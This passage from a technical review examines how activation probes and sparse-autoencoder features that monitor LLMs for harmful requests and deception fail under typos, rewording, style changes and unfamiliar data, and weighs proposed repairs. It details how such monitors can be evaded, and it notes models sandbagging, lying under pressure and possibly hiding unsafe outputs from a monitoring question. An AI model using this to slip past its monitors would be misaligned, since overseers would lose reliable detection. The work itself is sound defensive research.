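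David and colleagues then applied up to five edits to each test prompt. They misspelt the last word and an earlier one, wrongly capitalised a letter (as in "HOw do I"), replaced a final question mark with a full stop, and added or removed a final full stop. Not every edit fits every prompt, and on average 3.3 characters changed. Each edit is a common slip, but they do not claim that users typically make this combination. The combination is a stress test, and most of the edits are close to the token that the probe reads.

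The AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.9925, while the detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The probe therefore missed 146 of every 1,000 malicious prompts, up from 26. The bell-curve model from the first section predicts a similar drop in detection rate for those AUCs, from about 96% to about 87%.

Resetting the threshold does not restore the original performance. The 85.4% was measured after a reset that held false positives at 1% on the misspelt prompts. A reset would have worked if every malicious score had dropped by the same amount, as in the invented table in the first section. Here most scores in both classes hardly changed, but a minority changed a lot. For one malicious prompt in twenty, the score fell by at least 0.49, apparently on the probability scale from 0 to 1, and for one harmless prompt in twenty, it rose by at least 0.185. Some malicious prompts now score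 no higher than many harmless ones, so any threshold low enough to catch them also flags harmless prompts with similar scores. Even at 5% false positives, the probe catches 96.7% of the misspelt malicious prompts, slightly less than it caught on clean text at 1%.

### Reading more than one token

A small neural network, though more complex than the linear probe, did no better when it read only the same end-of-turn activation. It lost 12.5 points of detection, compared with 12.0 for the linear probe. Reading more tokens did help. David and colleagues compared the linear probe with four designs that read more than one token, three of them modelled on the probes that Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models. They also ran a harsher test, with a typo in every second word of the message. The table gives the change in detection at 1% false positives, in percentage points.

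| Probe | Tokens it reads | Edits mostly near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | End-of-turn token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, on the average activation | Last 16 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small network on each token, then an average (MLP) | All | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Small network, then an average with learned weights (attention) | All | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Small network, then the highest values (MultiMax) | All | −0.5 | −3.9 |

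When the typos are near the end of the message, a probe that reads the whole message still has many unchanged tokens to read and loses almost no performance. When the typos are spread throughout, the ranking of the probes partly reverses, and the design that lost the least with typos near the end loses the most. The single-token probe loses less with typos throughout than with typos near the end, probably because fewer of them are right beside the token it reads.

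David and colleagues attribute the 16.8-point loss to weighting all tokens equally, since a plain average cannot discount misspelt tokens as learned weights or a maximum can. This is plausible but incomplete, because the probe on the last 16 tokens also weights them equally and loses only 4.5 points. The small network may exaggerate the effect of a misspelt token before the averaging, which a plain linear probe over the whole message could have tested. Attention and MultiMax also have only a modest advantage over the single-token probe in this test, about three points, and their own losses varied across the five folds with a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.8 points.

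Reading more tokens can reduce accuracy on clean text. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), a detector that reads the last token has an average AUC of 0.952 across 20 domains. Averaging over all tokens lowers it to 0.853, and taking the maximum lowers it to 0.885. In an OpenAI study, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) also found that averaging raw activations or taking their maximum did worse than reading the last token.

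Learned weights seem to avoid much of this loss of accuracy. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) tests probes on a different safety dataset from the one used in training, and reports an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 53.3 for simple pooling and 64.8 when the probe learns how much weight to give each token and layer. An operator who wants protection from typos without losing accuracy on clean text would therefore do better to try attention than a plain average. This means replacing the probe, but David and colleagues also tested two repairs that keep the single-token design.

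### Training on misspelt prompts

One fix is to put typos in the training data. David and colleagues used four kinds of edit near the end of each training prompt: a typo in the last word, a missing or extra full stop, an early capital, and a changed final punctuation mark. They applied each kind with a 50% chance and made at least one edit to every prompt. They then retrained the linear probe and tested it on the same fixed combination of edits as before.

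Detection on misspelt prompts rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, and on clean prompts it stayed about the same, at 97.5%. The repaired probe takes no more compute to run, but the repair requires running the model again on altered copies of the training prompts, and the developer has to guess what errors users will make.

Correctly guessing which edits to train on gives only partial protection. The retraining included messages with the final full stop replaced by a slash, but that edit alone still left detection at 93.8%, as low as the full combination of edits did. The test also favoured retraining, since most of the test edits were of kinds used in training. David and colleagues report no result for the retrained probe on typos spread over the whole message.

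### Reading after a fixed suffix

The other repair relies on a typo's effect fading within about ten tokens. The monitor adds its own tokens after the user's message and reads the last one. David and colleagues added a suffix of about 30 tokens with an instruction to reflect on the message and give a complete, accurate and clear answer.

The suffix doesn't have to affect the reply. As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The monitor adds the suffix to this cache, reads the activation at its end, and restores the cache to where the user's message ended. The model then generates its reply from there.

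After retraining at the new position, the linear probe caught 99.26% of malicious prompts without typos and 98.65% of those with typos. This loss of 0.6 points is about a sixth of the loss that remains after training on typos. Distance from the typos only partly explains the smaller loss. When David and colleagues put the suffix in a separate system message, the rotation at its last token was about half as large as when they put the same suffix at the end of the user's message.

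The computing time the suffix adds depends on how many requests the server handles at once. On one A100 processor, it added less than 4 milliseconds for a single request. For 32 simultaneous requests, it added between 71 and 135 milliseconds, about 35% of the processing time for short prompts but 3% for the longest. It also used 3.75 megabytes of memory per request. David and colleagues did not test the suffix on text with typos in every second word. Their activation measurements suggest that this case could be harder, because after two well-separated typos, the combined effect was nearly double that of one.

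The wording of the suffix mattered a great deal. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, compared several suffixes on datasets that the probe had not seen in training. With Llama-3.1-8B, a neutral suffix much like the original one lowered average detection at 1% false positives from 30.9% to 21.8%, while a suffix that told the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign raised it to 50.5%. With Gemma-4-12B, the neutral suffix raised detection by 17.3 points and the classifying suffix raised it by 24.2. With Qwen3.5-9B, each raised it by about 4.5 points. None of these prompts had added typos. David and Fomin assume that the protection against typos found in the earlier paper carries over, but nobody appears to have checked this for the suffix that works best.

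Outside evidence also supports having the probe read after added text. Tillman and Mossing appended a question to each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and probed a version of GPT-4o at the end of the question. This probe needed fewer training examples than an ordinary last-token probe and generalised at least as well from English to other languages and between chat and non-chat text. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), probes that read an inserted marker for the start of the assistant's turn are more accurate than probes that read the last generated token, although this comparison uses training accuracy. Neither study tests typos. Tillman and Mossing also warn that a model that had learned to cover for unsafe outputs might recognise the monitoring question and take it as a cue to do so. Probes that add no text avoid this risk.

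Moving the readout can also change what the probe detects. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared two positions in 15 models. The harm signal at the last token of the user's instruction was largely independent of whether the model went on to refuse, while the signal at the last token before the reply followed the model's decision. The later position caught more harmful prompts, but a probe that detects a plan to refuse is of little use when the model is about to comply. The suffix probe also reads a late position, and its high detection rate does not show which of these signals it uses.

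The best position for a probe to read depends on the kind of attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 65% of the harmful requests in one dataset when it read the last token before the reply, and 43% when it read the last token of the user's message. For injections hidden in emails, it caught 29% at the last token before the reply and 71% at the last token of the user's message.

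### Whether the meaning survives

These misses count as probe errors only if the typos leave the user's intent unchanged. To check this, David and colleagues had each of the three models answer 50 harmless and 50 malicious prompts in three versions: clean, with the combined edits, and with a typo in every second word. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compared each reply to a misspelt prompt with the reply to the clean one. It judged that the model had understood the same intent in 94.6% of 594 pairs, but that the replies were substantively equivalent in only 76.6%.

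The blog post attributes the 76.6% to the edits near the end alone, but the figure covers both kinds of typo, and they differ considerably. The rates for each model imply the following averages:

| | Intent preserved | Replies equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Combined edits, mostly near the end | 99% | 88% |
| Typos in every second word | 91% | 66% |

The assumption therefore holds well for the edits that lowered the probe's score by 12 points. It is weaker for the harsher test, where some of the probe's apparent errors may come from prompts that the model could no longer process correctly. Lee and Lee likewise found that Korean typos affecting a quarter of the syllables can reduce a model's accuracy on exam questions by up to 10 percentage points.

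Typos can also change whether a model refuses. The decision flipped in 27 of the 294 malicious pairs, 12 towards refusal and 15 towards compliance. In one example, Llama refused to help a user break into the Pentagon, but when every second word was misspelt, it offered general information about the building's security measures. The user's intent was the same in both versions, so a monitor should still flag the misspelt one. Flagging matters more in that case because the model didn't refuse.

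### Unfamiliar datasets and other limits

All the probe tests in *Latent Undertow* use one layer of one model. The other two models show a similar decay in their activations, but probes on those models might be affected more or less. Some of the edits change how the text splits into tokens, and the probe tests do not separate the effect of this change from that of the misspelling itself. The results apply most directly to probes that read user messages. A deception probe usually reads text the model has written, where typos are much rarer.

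A bigger limitation is that the training and test prompts in the main experiment came from the same 29 datasets, so a probe can do well partly by recognising each dataset's style. Fomin had already measured the effect of this overlap by leaving one dataset out of training at a time and testing on it. Across four models, ordinary cross-validation gave AUCs 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher than this method did.

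David and colleagues ran the same test on their own probes and found that unfamiliar datasets reduced performance far more than typing errors did. Even without typos, the linear probe's average AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.814, and its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 97.4% to 38.9%, averaged over the seven datasets that contain both classes. At its default threshold, it flagged 99.6% of the prompts in a collection of harmless tool-using conversations.

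Typos reduced detection by a further 3.5 points, to 35.4%. The loss is smaller than 12 points partly because detection was already low on several datasets. On the two datasets where the probe still worked well, typos reduced detection from 93.5% to 85.4% and from 82.4% to 71.2%, much as in the main experiment.

In this harder test, the suffix raised detection on clean text from 38.9% to 47.2%. This conflicts with David and Fomin's later finding that a similar suffix lowers detection in the same model, on a partly different set of datasets. The suffix did not protect against typos, which lowered detection by 4.5 points with it and slightly less without it. The near-complete protection in the main experiment has therefore been shown only for prompts from datasets that the probe was trained on.

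## Rewording, style and new settings

In the last tests described above, unfamiliar datasets reduced a probe's detection rate far more than typing errors did. When a probe fails, the signal may be gone from the activations, or the probe may be missing it. With new wording, a likely reason for missing it is that the probe learned a shortcut, which is some other feature that accompanied the property in the training data, such as the phrasing of one benchmark. Better training data can fix a shortcut but won't help if the model no longer computes the signal.

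### Telling a shortcut from a lost signal

The usual test applies a frozen probe to altered text, but a low score is consistent with both explanations. Comparing the frozen probe with one retrained on both the original and altered text helps distinguish between the explanations.

| Frozen probe on altered text | Refitted probe on altered text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The probe is robust to the alteration |
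| Fails | Works | The probe relied on something that the alteration changed |
| Fails | Fails | The signal has weakened, at least at that layer and token |

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) refits probes on half of each deception dataset and tests them on the other half, using the results as a ceiling for probe performance on that dataset. A refitted probe can learn new shortcuts, so a stricter test is to train it on some kinds of alteration and test it on others.

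### Truth in unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used refitted probes to test whether models still distinguish true from false statements when the wording becomes unusual. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. The True-False dataset contains simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. For the other three (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA), they turned multiple-choice questions into statements by joining each question to one of its possible answers.

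They altered the statements in five ways: adding one to five typos, inserting stray punctuation, negating the statement (and reversing its label), inverting the word order as in "Much to learn, you still have", or machine-translating the statement into French or Spanish. For each altered dataset, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the activation at the statement's last token. They also used P(True), which needs no probe. For this method, they gave the model six worked examples, asked whether the statement was correct, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

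To place all these alterations on one scale, Haller and colleagues measured each statement's perplexity, which is high when the model finds the text improbable. For a statement of N tokens u₁ … u_N it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁) )

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If a typo lowers the probability of one token in ten to 1/100,000, the perplexity rises to 25. Text that resembles a model's training data should have a low perplexity. Haller and colleagues checked this with OLMo, a model whose training data are public, and found a correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and how often a statement's short token sequences occur in those data.

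They then fitted a straight line for each model and dataset, to predict the probe's AUC from average perplexity. A flat line means that unfamiliar wording does no harm. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements, and all three declined as perplexity rose. The slopes were −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for P(True). (The paper's appendix has the first two figures the other way round, so the difference between them means little.)

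Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardized, which normally means that both variables are expressed in standard deviations. With one predictor, a slope standardized this way equals the correlation, so it can't be steeper than −1. Some of their slopes are much steeper, down to −5.30, so they must have used another scaling, and the slopes can't be read as the number of AUC points lost.

Slopes also need care when compared between models. On True-False, the neural-network probe had its steepest slope in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B (−1.53), and its flattest in Gemma 3 4B (−0.07). The larger model isn't necessarily less robust, because larger models tend to give all text a lower perplexity, so the same fall in AUC may occur over a narrower perplexity range and produce a steeper slope. A flat slope can also mean that the probe performed poorly from the start. Haller and colleagues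 left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes because its AUC was only 0.59 on unaltered text.

### Whether the text is simply harder to read

Some of the decline may occur because the model no longer understands the statement. A few random typos in a short sentence can easily garble the one name that determines whether it is true. The P(True) results fit this explanation, since the model's own answers on True-False got worse at least as quickly as the probes did. Haller and colleagues also repeated the analysis on only the MMLU questions that the model answers correctly, and the decline was no less steep (a slope of −0.67, against −0.53 for all questions). But the model answered those questions in their original wording, so this doesn't show that it understood the altered versions.

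Perplexity doesn't capture everything that affects a probe's performance. Translating the text into French and Spanish barely changed perplexity, but it lowered the AUC more than that change would predict. Translation errors could explain part of the drop, and a model may also have learned fewer facts in French than in English.

Negation had almost no effect on perplexity or on the refitted probes. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that frozen truth probes fail on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. Together, the two results clearly fit the table's middle row, because the model still separates true from false but the frozen probe was relying on something else.

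Haller and colleagues conclude that representations of truth collapse under superficial changes. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they read only the last token and chose the layer that worked best on unaltered text. Inverting the word order puts a different word last, and a typo in the last word can rotate the activation a great deal, as the previous section described. The signal might have survived at another token or in another layer. Their probes also detect whether a statement is true rather than whether the speaker intends to deceive.

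### Frozen probes on new phrasing and new styles

Results for frozen probes on reworded text range from good to very poor. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports on a probe that detects correct answers. On held-out questions, when the answers began with stock phrases such as "To be precise" or "Simply put", its AUC was 0.926, about 7% lower than before. This is a mild test, because the rest of each answer kept its wording.

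Zolfaghari tested larger changes in wording on probes that distinguish a model trained on wrong answers from its honestly trained twin. He reworded 106 questions by substituting words, restructuring sentences, or translating into another language and back. In all five models, the AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original material and between 0.52 and 0.59 on the reworded questions. The size of the change made little difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.587 after word substitution and 0.579 after back-translation, whereas the lighter edits should have lowered it less if wording were the whole cause. The probes may rely partly on exact phrasing, but much of the fall may have come from unfamiliar questions, because the reworded ones were drawn from a held-out set.

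The best evidence that a probe can fail while the signal survives comes from *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. The study trained probes on Gemma 3 models that had answered factual questions after an instruction to be honest or to give false answers. On ordinary text the AUC was at least 0.998. The study then changed the style in eight ways, with pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic versions. A summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* on the site Paper Notes gives the average AUC for two of the models:

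| Probe's training data | Test data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Ordinary text and four styles | The same four styles | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Ordinary text and four styles | The other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The probe for the larger model did no better than chance on average, although an average near 0.5 can also occur if the ranking reverses in some styles but not others. Training the probe on four styles restored almost all of its performance on four held-out styles. The signal must have been linearly decodable all along, but the original training data were too uniform for the probe to learn a version that holds across styles. The fix requires little beyond generating the extra examples.

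It is less clear what the repaired probe detects. The labels are based on the instruction the model was given, and in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may not have deceived, since it sometimes answered correctly anyway. A probe with an AUC near 1 on such labels must be detecting the instruction to lie, whether or not the model lied. The study ruled out the possibility that the probe merely detects the model's uncertainty about its next token, because removing the part of the signal that uncertainty could predict lowered the AUC by at most 0.004.

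### Shortcuts in probes for harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tried to identify the shortcuts directly. They trained probes on the last token's activation in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using one collection of harmless prompts and one of harmful requests. On new prompts from the same two collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. On two other collections of harmful requests, they caught between 0% and 43%. The probes used a fixed threshold, and a lower one might have caught some of the requests they missed.

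They then trained a naive Bayes classifier on counts of words and short word sequences, without using activations. On prompts from the training collections it scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. These collections can therefore be distinguished by vocabulary alone, but this doesn't show that the probes use vocabulary, since a probe could reach the same accuracy by recognising harm.

To test what the probes rely on, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts to remove that structure, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had evidently learned the typical form of a harmful request. They also reacted to individual words,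 flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

The first of these figures may be somewhat too high. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for replacements that sound or look like the original words, and one example in their instructions changes "launder money" to "lauder clothes". A model could well treat that as a misspelt request about money laundering, just as Llama treated "Crance" as France.

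When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, even on the collections where the probes had failed. So the models can recognise harm in these requests. But the question makes a model work out an answer, which may not be present in its activation at the end of an ordinary request. Refitted probes reach more than 98% on the same collections (the table's middle row), but word counts do nearly as well, so the refitted probes may have found new shortcuts.

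### Honest answers that look like lies

Deception probes can also fail when a model plays a role. In a test by Natarajan and colleagues, the model is a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe, trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive, flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that it may flag honesty when the role calls for a lie. Across all such questions, its AUC was 0.374, worse than chance.

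Tests by von Klinski and colleagues show how common such mix-ups are. Besides their test of obedience to a formatting instruction, they built one in which the false answer is more probable than the true one, and another in which the model plays a character who privately believes the falsehood. Some earlier probes passed these two tests and others failed badly. On the obedience test, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUC below 0.4. The exception scored 0.956, but it scored 0.196 in ordinary role-play, where it ranked answers the wrong way round.

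Much of their own probe's advantage comes from the training questions that require a wrong answer. On these questions the false answer is the obedient one, so a probe can't succeed by detecting obedience. An earlier probe with similar training data but no such questions scored 0.105 on the obedience test, while theirs scored 1.000. When true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, the earlier probe scored 0.885 and theirs 0.976. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the added questions train the probe on what the test measures. The improvement on personas is better evidence, since the training data contained no personas.

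Unknown shortcuts probably remain. For another earlier probe, researchers ask the model "Did you lie?" after each answer and read the activation at its reply. This probe passed all three tests almost perfectly in Gemma 4 31B but scored only 0.171 on the persona test.

A shortcut can also make a probe look more general than it is. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every lie followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe could have scored perfectly by detecting the invitation.

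### Different kinds of lie

Even a probe without obvious shortcuts may detect only some kinds of lie. Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025), a collection of honest and deceptive answers from six scenarios, to test detectors on a wider range. Natarajan and colleagues used parts of it, together with the MASK benchmark, in which models have an incentive to contradict what they know, and the test sets of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The table gives AUCs for Gemma 2 9B on five of their ten datasets:

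| Dataset | Default probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (Liars' Bench) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Known facts under pressure (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The default probe is nearly perfect when the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, which closely resembles the probe's training. It does much worse when the motive for lying comes from the situation.

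To build the targeted probes, Natarajan and colleagues kept the true and false statements from the default training set and changed the pair of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. A concealment pair, for example, contrasts an instruction to hide information with one to be open about it. Probes trained with concealment pairs worked well for sandbagging, and a probe trained with a pair about lying under pressure worked best for known facts.

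The average gain depends heavily on how the operator chooses the pair. Choosing one pair for all ten datasets, using 150 labelled examples from three of them, raised the average AUC from the default probe's 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset after seeing the scores raised it to 0.797, but this overstates the gain because it picks the highest of many scores.

Natarajan and colleagues chose the best pair on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, where it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception, on which the matching probe beat the default for 12 of the 16 kinds but was among the three best for only 8. An operator who knows what kind of lie to expect can therefore benefit somewhat from a targeted pair, but on the hardest dataset the probe is still too weak to use as a monitor.

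One alternative is to train on many kinds of lie at once. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) measured transfer between kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes for five kinds of truth worked on one another's data. A probe for "expectation-inverted lying" had an AUC of about 0.28 on the same data, and a probe for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also failed to transfer. However, a single probe trained on all these kinds together did well on each of them. The model therefore has a direction that covers them all, but training on one kind is not enough to find it.

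The same study found that sycophancy had more in common with the other kinds of lie before chat training than after it. Part of the difference between them therefore arises in that training, and a later version of a model could have a different pattern.

A probe might also fail on a new kind of lie just because another layer represents it better. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* separates this possibility from a real difference in direction with three measurements:

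1. It tests the original probe on the new kind of lie, at the layer that was best for the old kind.
2. It applies the same weights at the layer that is best for the new kind.
3. It trains the probe again at that second layer, still on the old kind of lie.

On net, the later measurements lowered AUC slightly, by 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.028 in the 27-billion one. They should have raised it if the wrong layer were the problem. Gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 remained. The study's explanation is that the two kinds of lie separate from honest answers along different directions, so no choice of layer makes one probe work for both.

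### One direction among many

The 20 to 100 usable directions that Boxo and colleagues found, as the first section described, help to explain these results. After each round of training, they deleted the probe's direction by replacing the activation h with

h′ = h − (w·h / |w|²) w

which has no component along w. If w pointed exactly along the line between the average honest activation and the average deceptive one, a single deletion would make the two averages equal, and a new logistic regression would have nothing left to fit. That dozens of further rounds succeeded means that each fitted w captured only part of the difference.

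A linear probe's single weight vector w can combine many weak signals or depend mostly on one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 perpendicular directions each separate lies from honest answers by one standard deviation, with independent errors. A probe that uses only one direction has an AUC of 0.76. A probe that weights all 20 equally separates the classes by √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations and has an AUC of 0.999. If a change of style removes the signal in the direction the first probe uses, that probe's AUC falls to 0.5, while the combined probe's stays above 0.998.

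The actual models show a similar pattern. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* restricted probes to the activations' principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. With the first component alone, the AUC was between 0.61 and 0.80, and with the first five it was above 0.90 in all four models. This shows that the direction in which activations vary most is a poor guide to deception, and that a good probe has to combine several components. The study takes the result as evidence against a single deception direction, but a weighted sum of five components is itself a single direction in the full space.

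Uniform training data do little to make a probe spread its weight across several directions. If every lie in the training set follows the same template, the direction that encodes the template separates the classes perfectly, and the fit can put most of its weight there. Varied examples make that direction less reliable, so the fit has to put more weight on others. This would explain why adding four styles to the training data improved the probe's results on four styles that were not in it. A change that affects many directions at once would still defeat a probe that combines them.

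### Limiting the directions a probe can use

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, left the training data alone and restricted the directions. They trained probes on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on sandbagging and on two insider-trading tasks. In one of these tasks the ordinary probe already had an AUC of 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The table gives AUCs for the other task, in which the model reports to its manager, and for sandbagging:

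| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, trained on role-play | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, 14 or 15 components chosen with labels from the test task | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test task, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars used labels from part of the test task to choose components. They started with none and repeatedly added whichever of the first 100 most improved the AUC on that part, until no addition helped by more than 0.001. The probe's weights still came from role-play alone, and they measured the final AUC on the rest of the task. The probe did almost as well as one trained on the task itself, so the role-play data do contain what the probe needs, mixed with cues that don't transfer. The method has little use as a repair, because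 an operator who has labels for the new task can refit the probe.

A language model can choose components without such labels. For each component, the model read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how the two groups differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how well that difference would carry over to other settings. The highest rating was 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received it twice. These closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the label-based choice for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging.

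Simpler rules for choosing components did not work. A probe limited to the components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred no better, which suggests that those components carry many of the cues specific to role-play. A probe limited to the components that best separate honest from deceptive answers in the test task did well on insider trading but fell below chance on sandbagging. Some of those components probably separate honest from deceptive answers in opposite directions in role-play and sandbagging, so weights learned from one have the wrong sign for the other.

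These results all come from one model and one training dataset. On sandbagging, even the 19 chosen components score a deceptive answer higher than an honest one only about two-thirds of the time.

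## Whether sparse-autoencoder features are more or less stable than probes

Yoo and Skapars improved a deception probe by restricting it to a few well-chosen directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies tens of thousands of candidate directions, called features, and researchers usually label each one from the texts that activate it. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" responded to harmful requests in any wording, an operator could monitor that feature instead of training a probe on data that might contain shortcuts.

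### How a feature switches on and off

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature values z, and the decoder uses those values to build an approximation ĥ of the original activation:

z = φ(W h + b)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W has one row of weights per feature, and b has one offset per feature. Before φ is applied, feature i therefore has the score aᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ, which is the formula for a linear probe. But a probe learns its weights from labelled examples, whereas SAE training uses no labels and adjusts the weights until ĥ is close to h while only a few features are on.

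The function φ switches the other features off by setting their values to zero. In a ReLU SAE, a feature is off when its score is negative. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest scores, so whether a feature is on also depends on the other features' scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sparse autoencoder keeps only the k highest-scoring features, that k is 3, and that five features score 6.0, 4.1, 2.02, 2.00 and 0.7. The first three are on. A rewording then raises the third score to 2.05 and the fourth to 2.06. The fourth feature replaces the third, whose value drops from 2.02 to 0 even though its score rose. The output of a linear probe with the same weights as the third feature would have risen by 0.03.

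### Paraphrases and the cutoff

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rewording a text switches features off. Its main SAE has 12,288 features for one layer of GPT-2 and keeps only the top 128 active. GPT-4o paraphrased short web texts, and the researchers checked that the meaning survived. In one example, "Ad blockers are often painted as the enemy of online publishers" became "ad blockers are frequently seen as adversaries by online publishers". One feature ranked 128th for the original, only 0.018 above the cutoff, but fell to 134th for the paraphrase and switched off.

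This feature may already have been inactive. The SAE also sets negative scores to zero, and Huang and colleagues warn that the features in their examples often score zero or below even for the original text.

Their larger count shows that the distance from the cutoff matters a great deal. They sorted features into eight groups of equal size by how far each one scored above the cutoff on the original text. The table gives four of the groups:

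| Distance above the cutoff | Average rank, original | Average rank, paraphrase | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | 120 | 156 | 94% |
| 0.56 to 0.88 | 72 | 99 | 68% |
| 1.31 to 2.1 | 41 | 57 | 20% |
| Above 4.47 | 10 | 13 | 0.6% |

Across all eight groups, about half of the features dropped out. Competition for places in the top 128 seems to explain only part of this. In the second row, 68% of the features dropped out, although the average rank after paraphrasing was 99. Many of the features that dropped out probably still ranked in the top 128 but had a score of zero or below.

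If a paraphrase changes a feature's distance from the cutoff by a normally distributed amount with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a feature that starts at distance m drops out with probability

Φ(−(m + μ)/σ)

When μ is zero, a feature half a standard deviation above the cutoff drops out 31% of the time, and a feature three standard deviations above it drops out 0.1% of the time. The same reasoning applies to a fixed threshold. In a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, the dropout rate was about a quarter overall, ranging from 62% for the features closest to their thresholds to 1.5% for the farthest.

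Feature sensitivity is the chance that a feature that is on for a text stays on for a paraphrase. Common features (on for at least half of all activations) had a sensitivity above 0.95. For rare features (on for 0.5% to 5% of activations), average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, and dictionary size made almost no difference. A feature for deception or harmful requests would presumably be rare in ordinary text.

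Huang and colleagues got these figures by running the SAE on the average activation of each text, although it was trained on single-token activations. Averaged activations may produce more scores near the cutoff than the activations a monitor would normally read.

### Training features to survive a paraphrase

Huang and colleagues also propose a repair, which adds a penalty to the SAE's training. For each feature i that is on for the original text, the penalty is

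λ · max(0, γ − (aᵢ(x′) − B(x′)))

where x′ is the paraphrase, B(x′) is a smooth average of the eight scores just below the cutoff, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty disappears once the feature's score on the paraphrase exceeds those competitors by γ, which they set to 0.01. On texts that had played no part in designing the repair, it raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555, and the SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as before. A cruder method, which widened the gap at the cutoff for every text, lowered sensitivity by 15.6 points and quadrupled the reconstruction error.

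The repaired features probably would not make better detectors. In a further check, the repair raised the share of rare features that stayed on for a paraphrase of the same text from 69.0% to 75.5%. But it also raised the share that were on for a paraphrase of a different text from 45.2% to 50.7%, so the gap grew by only one point. Most of the improvement seems to come from features that switch on more easily for any text. The repair also did little in other models, adding 1.7 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and subtracting 0.8 in Gemma 2 9B.

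### Changing one word

Paraphrases change many words at once. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed only one token and compared the strongest features before and after:

overlap = |I_k(z) ∩ I_k(z′)| / k

Here I_k(z) is the set of the k features with the highest values. If 70 of the 100 strongest features are the same for both texts, the overlap is 70%. The researchers used short texts, such as harmful requests, news headlines and film reviews, and tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and took the SAE features from the last token, which was usually some distance from the change.

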